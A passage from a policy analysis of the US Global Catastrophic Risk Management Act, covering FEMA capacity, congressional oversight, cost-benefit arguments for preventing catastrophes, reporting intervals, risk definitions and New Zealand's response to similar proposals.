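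The cuts also affect the Surge Capacity Force, which lets FEMA borrow volunteers from other agencies in a disaster. Officials told GAO they expected about 240 volunteers for the 2026 hurricane season, down from 600 in 2025. A strategy that assumes the military is unavailable would rely more on civilian volunteers like these.

### Who in Congress could follow up

Both of the Act's original Senate sponsors will soon have left office. Rob Portman retired in January 2023, and Gary Peters, now the senior Democrat on the Senate homeland security committee, did not run for re-election in 2026 and leaves in January 2027. Michael McCaul, who introduced the House version, is also leaving. Maggie Hassan, who cosponsored the Senate bill, and Alex Padilla, who helped write the August 2022 substitute, have terms that last until January 2029. Either could take over, though they may no longer follow the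 Act.

Other members' committee posts give them a reason to be interested. As of August 2026, Rand Paul chaired the Senate homeland security committee, and Josh Hawley chaired its subcommittee on disaster management. Hawley has also proposed federal testing of advanced AI, one of the dangers in the 2024 assessment. Graves and Larsen wrote the FEMA reform bill and lead the House committee that receives the Act's assessment, so they are best placed to settle who would hold the Act's duties. Some of these posts may change when the new Congress meets in January 2027.

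GAO has suggested that Congress make FEMA report on its staffing needs before each hurricane season. If Congress agrees, it could require the report to state how many people are working on the catastrophic incident annex and when they expect to finish.

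## What the Act does not reach

The Act gives nobody in the federal government a new duty to prevent a catastrophe. It requires the Secretary of Homeland Security to assess the dangers, plan how to keep Americans alive after a catastrophe, and report to Congress. It lists sixteen sets of federal officials as partners for the assessment and the annexes. Riesgos Catastróficos Globales wrote that the law orders the government to establish "actions for prevention" and to develop a mitigation plan with sixteen agencies, but the U.S. Code contains neither order.

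### Prevention and response

The objection to this choice is that a plan for feeding survivors is useless if nobody survives. Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes*, argue that the United States spends far too little on preventing nuclear war, pandemics and AI disasters. They don't criticize the Act, and a footnote lists the original bill among "promising steps" and describes an interagency committee that the law lacks. But they would spend the money on measures that the Act doesn't require and that are almost all outside FEMA's work: prototype vaccines, safer laboratories, taking American missiles off hair-trigger alert, keeping AI out of nuclear command systems, and research on AI safety.

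One good reply is that most catastrophes would leave survivors. Shulman and Thornley cite Toby Ord's estimates of a 5% chance of full-scale nuclear war over the next century and a 0.1% chance of an existential catastrophe from nuclear war. On those figures, humanity could eventually recover from 49 of 50 such wars, and the survivors would need food. Shulman thinks emergency measures could reduce the resulting famine, though he still expects that billions would die.

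Another reply is that the assessment can push other agencies toward prevention, but this is weaker because nobody has to act on the assessment. New Zealand recently had a similar problem with fuel. In Scoop's *Hormuz Crisis Is A Symptom, Not Story*, the catastrophic risk researcher Matt Boyd says that he and his colleagues published a warning about the country's fuel supply in 2023, and that its foreign ministry modeled the exact scenario in July 2025. The country was still badly prepared when the crisis came, which he does not blame on a lack of foresight. Congress could reduce the risk of inaction by requiring each federal partner to state in writing what it will do about the assessment's findings.

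Shulman and Thornley give a hypothetical example in which there is a 10% chance that an engineered germ infects more than 1,000 people this decade, and a 10% chance that such an outbreak becomes an existential catastrophe. The overall risk is 1%. Safer research might halve the chance of the outbreak, and early detection might halve the chance that it becomes an existential catastrophe. Either one alone cuts the overall risk to 0.5%, and both together cut it to 0.25%. Prevention and response are equally valuable in this example, so the government should start with whichever is cheaper. If nothing can reduce the chance that an event becomes an existential catastrophe once it happens, as may be true of a very large asteroid strike, only prevention helps.

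Recent proposals for prevention each deal with one hazard. On 23 September 2026, lawmakers unveiled a bill to permanently ban artificial superintelligence and create a cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence (Barrett, 2026, *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*). The Future of Life Institute's proposed *AI Threat Prevention Act*, published on 4 December, would require independent safety tests before anyone uses or deploys certain AI systems, and would ban the most dangerous ones. Each proposal would give the government a preventive power over AI that the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act lacks, but would not create a general duty to prevent catastrophes.

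### What prevention would be worth

Shulman and Thornley make their case with cost-benefit analysis, which federal agencies already use for major regulations. Agencies put a dollar value on safety by estimating what people will pay for small reductions in their risk of death. If 10,000 people would each pay $700 to cut their risk by 1 in 10,000, they would together pay $7 million to save one life on average. Economists call this amount the *value of a statistical life*.

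The calculation covers a decade and counts only American lives:

1. A global catastrophe kills at least 5 billion people. The world has fewer than 9 billion, so each American's chance of dying in one is at least 5/9, if everyone faces the same risk.
2. A program of preventive measures cuts the chance of such a catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points. That lowers each American's risk of death by about 0.055 points.
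3. Across 330 million Americans, this saves 181,500 lives on average.
4. At $7 million each, the lowest value the Department of Transportation uses, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion.
5. The benefit arrives at the end of the decade, so they discount it by 7% a year: $1.27 trillion ÷ 1.07^10 = $646 billion.

They expect the program to cost less than $400 billion, so it passes. They chose several cautious assumptions, but the result is sensitive to some of them. The last two rows below apply their method to less favorable figures.

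| Assumption | Benefit | Benefit per dollar of cost |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Main calculation | $646 billion | $1.60 |
| Counting only Americans alive today | $517 billion | $1.30 |
| Risk falls by 0.5 points, their own best guess | $3.2 trillion | $8 |
| The same, with $11.8 million per life and a 3% discount rate | $8.05 trillion | $20 |
| $100,000 per year of healthy life, instead of a value per life | $412 billion | $1.03 |
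| $50,000 per year of healthy life | $206 billion | $0.50 |
| Risk falls by only 0.01 points | $65 billion | $0.16 |

The most doubtful number is the 0.1-point reduction. Shulman and Thornley ask readers to imagine a large set of possible worlds and claim that the program would prevent a catastrophe in at least 1 in 1,000 of them. They rely on the claim's plausibility and admit that a full defense would take more space. The program would break even if it prevented a catastrophe in about 1 in 1,600 worlds.

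Whether the program could cut the risk by 0.1 percentage points over a decade depends on how large the risk is. Ord's estimates for the next century are 10% for AI, 3% for engineered pandemics and 5% for nuclear war, which combine to 17%, or about 1.85% per decade. A 0.1-point cut would remove about a twentieth of that risk. But if the true risk were 0.1% per decade, the program would have to eliminate it entirely to achieve the same cut.

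Some of the other assumptions are also open to challenge:

- *A full-scale nuclear war kills at least 5 billion people.* Scientists disagree about nuclear winter, so it might not. Leaving nuclear war out still gives a risk of about 1.3% per decade.
- *Americans face the same risk as everyone else.* They might do better in a famine, because the country grows so much grain, but worse in a nuclear war.
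- *The program is worth funding as a whole.* Of the roughly $320 billion in costs they itemize, about $300 billion is for biological threats and only $10 billion for AI, which accounts for more than half of their estimated risk. A good average could hide some bad purchases.

There is a strong argument for the biological spending. COVID-19 cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion, and pandemics that bad have struck about once a century. Cutting the yearly chance of one from 1% to 0.8% would be worth $32 billion a year, slightly more than the measures would cost. This argument doesn't depend on forecasting an unprecedented disaster, and it is probably the best one to put to Congress.

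They deliberately leave future generations out of the main calculation. If the loss of all future people counted as an overwhelming moral loss, governments could justify very heavy taxes for tiny reductions in risk, and voters would reject that. Boyd and Wilson, by contrast, think a fair process has to consider future generations as well as solidarity with people alive now, and they want officials to ask the public how much future lives matter.

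As a compromise, Shulman and Thornley propose counting what citizens would willingly pay for the future. Their example is refuges, well-stocked shelters from which a small group could rebuild civilization. Refuges would save few people alive today, so they fail an ordinary cost-benefit test. But if Americans would pay an average of $5 a year for them, the government could justify spending $1.65 billion a year. The Act's strategy for basic needs does not specifically call for refuges.

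Shulman and Thornley want executive orders and statutes to make cost-benefit analysis part of government decisions. This would fill a gap in the Act, which requires an assessment of how large the risks are but not of which countermeasures are worth their cost. The analysis would also need probability estimates, which Willis and colleagues mostly declined to give.

### Who should own the subject

The Act creates no permanent office for catastrophic risk, although FAS, like Carson and Rogers, supported the original bill partly because it would coordinate agencies' separate efforts. The best defense of the law is that specialists already watch most of the hazards, and another committee might only add meetings.

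That defense works for single hazards but not for combinations of them, or for dangers that no agency considers its own. The harder choice is where to put a permanent body:

| | White House committee | Lead agency |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Power over other departments | Strong while the President is interested | Weak, since it can only ask |
| Staff and records | Few staff, many of whom leave with the President | Permanent staff and files |
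| Political independence | Low | Higher if an outside research center does the analysis |
| Accountability to Congress | Harder, since White House advisers often decline to testify | Easier, since agency heads testify regularly |
| Likeliest way to fail | A new President ignores it | Hurricanes and floods take up its time |

Boyd and Wilson argue that a body responsible for global catastrophic risk should be anticipatory, central, coordinating, apolitical, transparent, adaptive and accountable. A White House committee is central and good at coordinating, but it can hardly be apolitical. An agency is easier to hold to account but has trouble coordinating other agencies of equal rank.

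It would make sense for a small permanent office in an agency to commission the assessments and keep the records, and for a named official on the National Security Council staff to make other departments contribute. Congress would have to choose the agency carefully, because it has not decided whether FEMA should stay in DHS. Hagerty Consulting's *Stan Gimont Contributes to Bipartisan Policy Center Analysis on FEMA Reform* lists this question among the most consequential in emergency management.

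A 2026 bill, the NCARS Act, might provide part of this. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Endorsement of the National Coordination on Adaptation and Resilience for Security* (2026), it would amend the National Security Act of 1947, the law that created the National Security Council, to establish a lasting, coordinated federal approach to resilience. A new President could not abolish a system written into statute as easily as one created by executive order. Judging by its name, the bill is about withstanding disasters, so it would probably do more for coordination than prevention.

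### Ten years between reports

The Honest Broker recommends updating the assessment every year or two. Ten years is certainly long by the standards of other federal reports:

| Report | Required interval |
| --- | --- |
| National Preparedness Report | 1 year |
| Intelligence agencies' Annual Threat Assessment | 1 year |
| Plan for research on global environmental change | 3 years |
| Quadrennial Homeland Security Review | 4 years |
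| National Climate Assessment | 4 years |
| Global catastrophic risk assessment | 10 years |

The schedule could also let two full presidential terms pass without a new report. The law required reports in December 2023 and December 2033, and the terms beginning in January 2025 and January 2029 both fall between those dates. Advances in AI have already made parts of the first assessment out of date.

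The argument for a long interval between reports is that good assessments take time and some hazards barely change. Frequent reports can become routine and go unread, and a shorter interval does not guarantee that they arrive on time, since DHS has missed every deadline for its four-yearly review. The law also allows the Secretary to report early, though busy departments seldom do optional work.

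A full assessment every four years, due in the second year of each presidential term, would reach every President in time to affect a budget. Short updates in between could keep estimates for the fastest-changing hazards current.

### Collapse and lasting oppression

The Act counts only human extinction as existential risk. Ord's definition, which Shulman and Thornley use, also covers a permanent collapse of civilization and a worldwide dictatorship that never ends.

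The Secretary should already assess both of those outcomes as global catastrophic risks, so the narrower definition matters less than it seems. A wider definition would not affect the annexes or the exercise either, because they deal with catastrophic incidents.

It would change the reports to Congress by letting the Secretary use more of the existing estimates, many of which combine extinction with other permanent losses. For instance, one survey asked AI researchers a single question about extinction or "permanent and severe disempowerment", so its 5% median is not an estimate of extinction alone. Researchers would also have more reason to study recovery, including which seeds, tools and skills survivors would need to rebuild.

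The Act's definition has the advantage of clarity. Extinction has a plain meaning, but nobody can observe whether a collapse is permanent. Under Ord's definition, a catastrophe does not count if humanity recovers many thousands of years later, and DHS has no way to forecast that. The department would also have to make contentious judgments about which political systems count as lasting oppression. Congress could avoid most of these problems by keeping the definition and requiring a separate section on catastrophes from which recovery might take more than a century.

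### Continuity and warning

The Act doesn't require the review of continuity plans that Carson and Rogers had wanted, or a review of how well intelligence agencies could detect an approaching catastrophe.

Other officials do related work, and the Act's defenders could argue that it covers both jobs. Presidents set continuity policy, much of it secret, and President Trump ordered a review in March 2025, but a President can cancel a review that only an executive order requires. The intelligence agencies brief Congress on threats every year, but these briefings do not test whether the warning systems work. Congress could easily fix this by restoring the two reviews and adding the Director of National Intelligence to the list of partners.

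Better warning would also take new equipment, because spying cannot reveal many of these dangers. Shulman and Thornley propose, among other measures, a *Nucleic Acid Observatory*, which would sample rivers and wastewater for genetic material that is becoming more common. It could detect a new germ even if nobody knew in advance what to look for. A network covering the United States would cost an estimated $18.4 billion to set up and $10.4 billion a year to run. It would help with pandemics but not with the other hazards.

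### The Act as a model abroad

In a post from New Zealand, Boyd and Nick Wilson, a public health professor, called the Act "world-leading" for requiring both a systematic assessment and plans to supply basic necessities. They also noted that the European Commission advises countries to look 25 to 35 years ahead and to assess even very rare risks if the likely damage exceeds 0.6% of national income. The Act's 30-year estimate falls within that range, but the Act sets no damage threshold. The European threshold would be a useful test for the comprehensive list of threats, but it is too low to define a global catastrophe, since Hurricane Katrina did damage worth nearly 1% of American national income in 2005.

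Boyd, Wilson and colleagues, in *Submission to the New Zealand Government*, suggested copying the Act or passing a broader "National Risk Assessment and Response Act". Their alternative would improve on the American law in several ways:

- The government would have to publish its assessment and consult the public.
- A Chief Risk Officer or a Parliamentary Commissioner for Extreme Risks could oversee the work, which would give the subject a permanent owner.
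- Where the assessment found that the country lacked something essential, the law would require the government to invest in it. Examples include seed stockpiles, coastal ships and factories for making fuel from crops.

The last of these would fix the Act's tendency to produce only reports. It would also be expensive, and Boyd and colleagues propose borrowing the money and repaying it over the life of whatever the government builds.

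The Act may suit New Zealand better than the United States. New Zealand can do little to prevent a nuclear war in the Northern Hemisphere, so it can mostly just plan for the consequences. Its greatest concern is losing trade. Adapt Research, Boyd's company, reports that the country has only 21 days' supply of diesel onshore at any time, and farmers need diesel to produce food. The United States has far more power to prevent a catastrophe, because it has thousands of nuclear weapons and several of the leading AI companies. A law about response leaves most of that power unused.

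New Zealand has not yet followed the advice. The PHCC, a public health communication center there, said in August 2025 that an official draft briefing on long-term hazards needed to confront global catastrophic risks. *From Disaster Response to Anticipatory Governance* also criticizes the draft for concentrating on familiar local hazards. A survey described by the PHCC found that most New Zealanders want the government to plan for global catastrophic risks, so lack of public support is probably not the main obstacle. After the 2026 fuel crisis, Boyd and other researchers asked for a National Vulnerability Register. A list of weaknesses, such as dependence on imported diesel, could help planners more than a list of hazards, because one weakness can matter in many disasters.

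Riesgos Catastróficos Globales has recommended that Spanish-speaking countries consider similar laws. Any country that writes one should copy the enacted text rather than the better-known bill, and should add the civilian strategy's deadline, which Congress removed.
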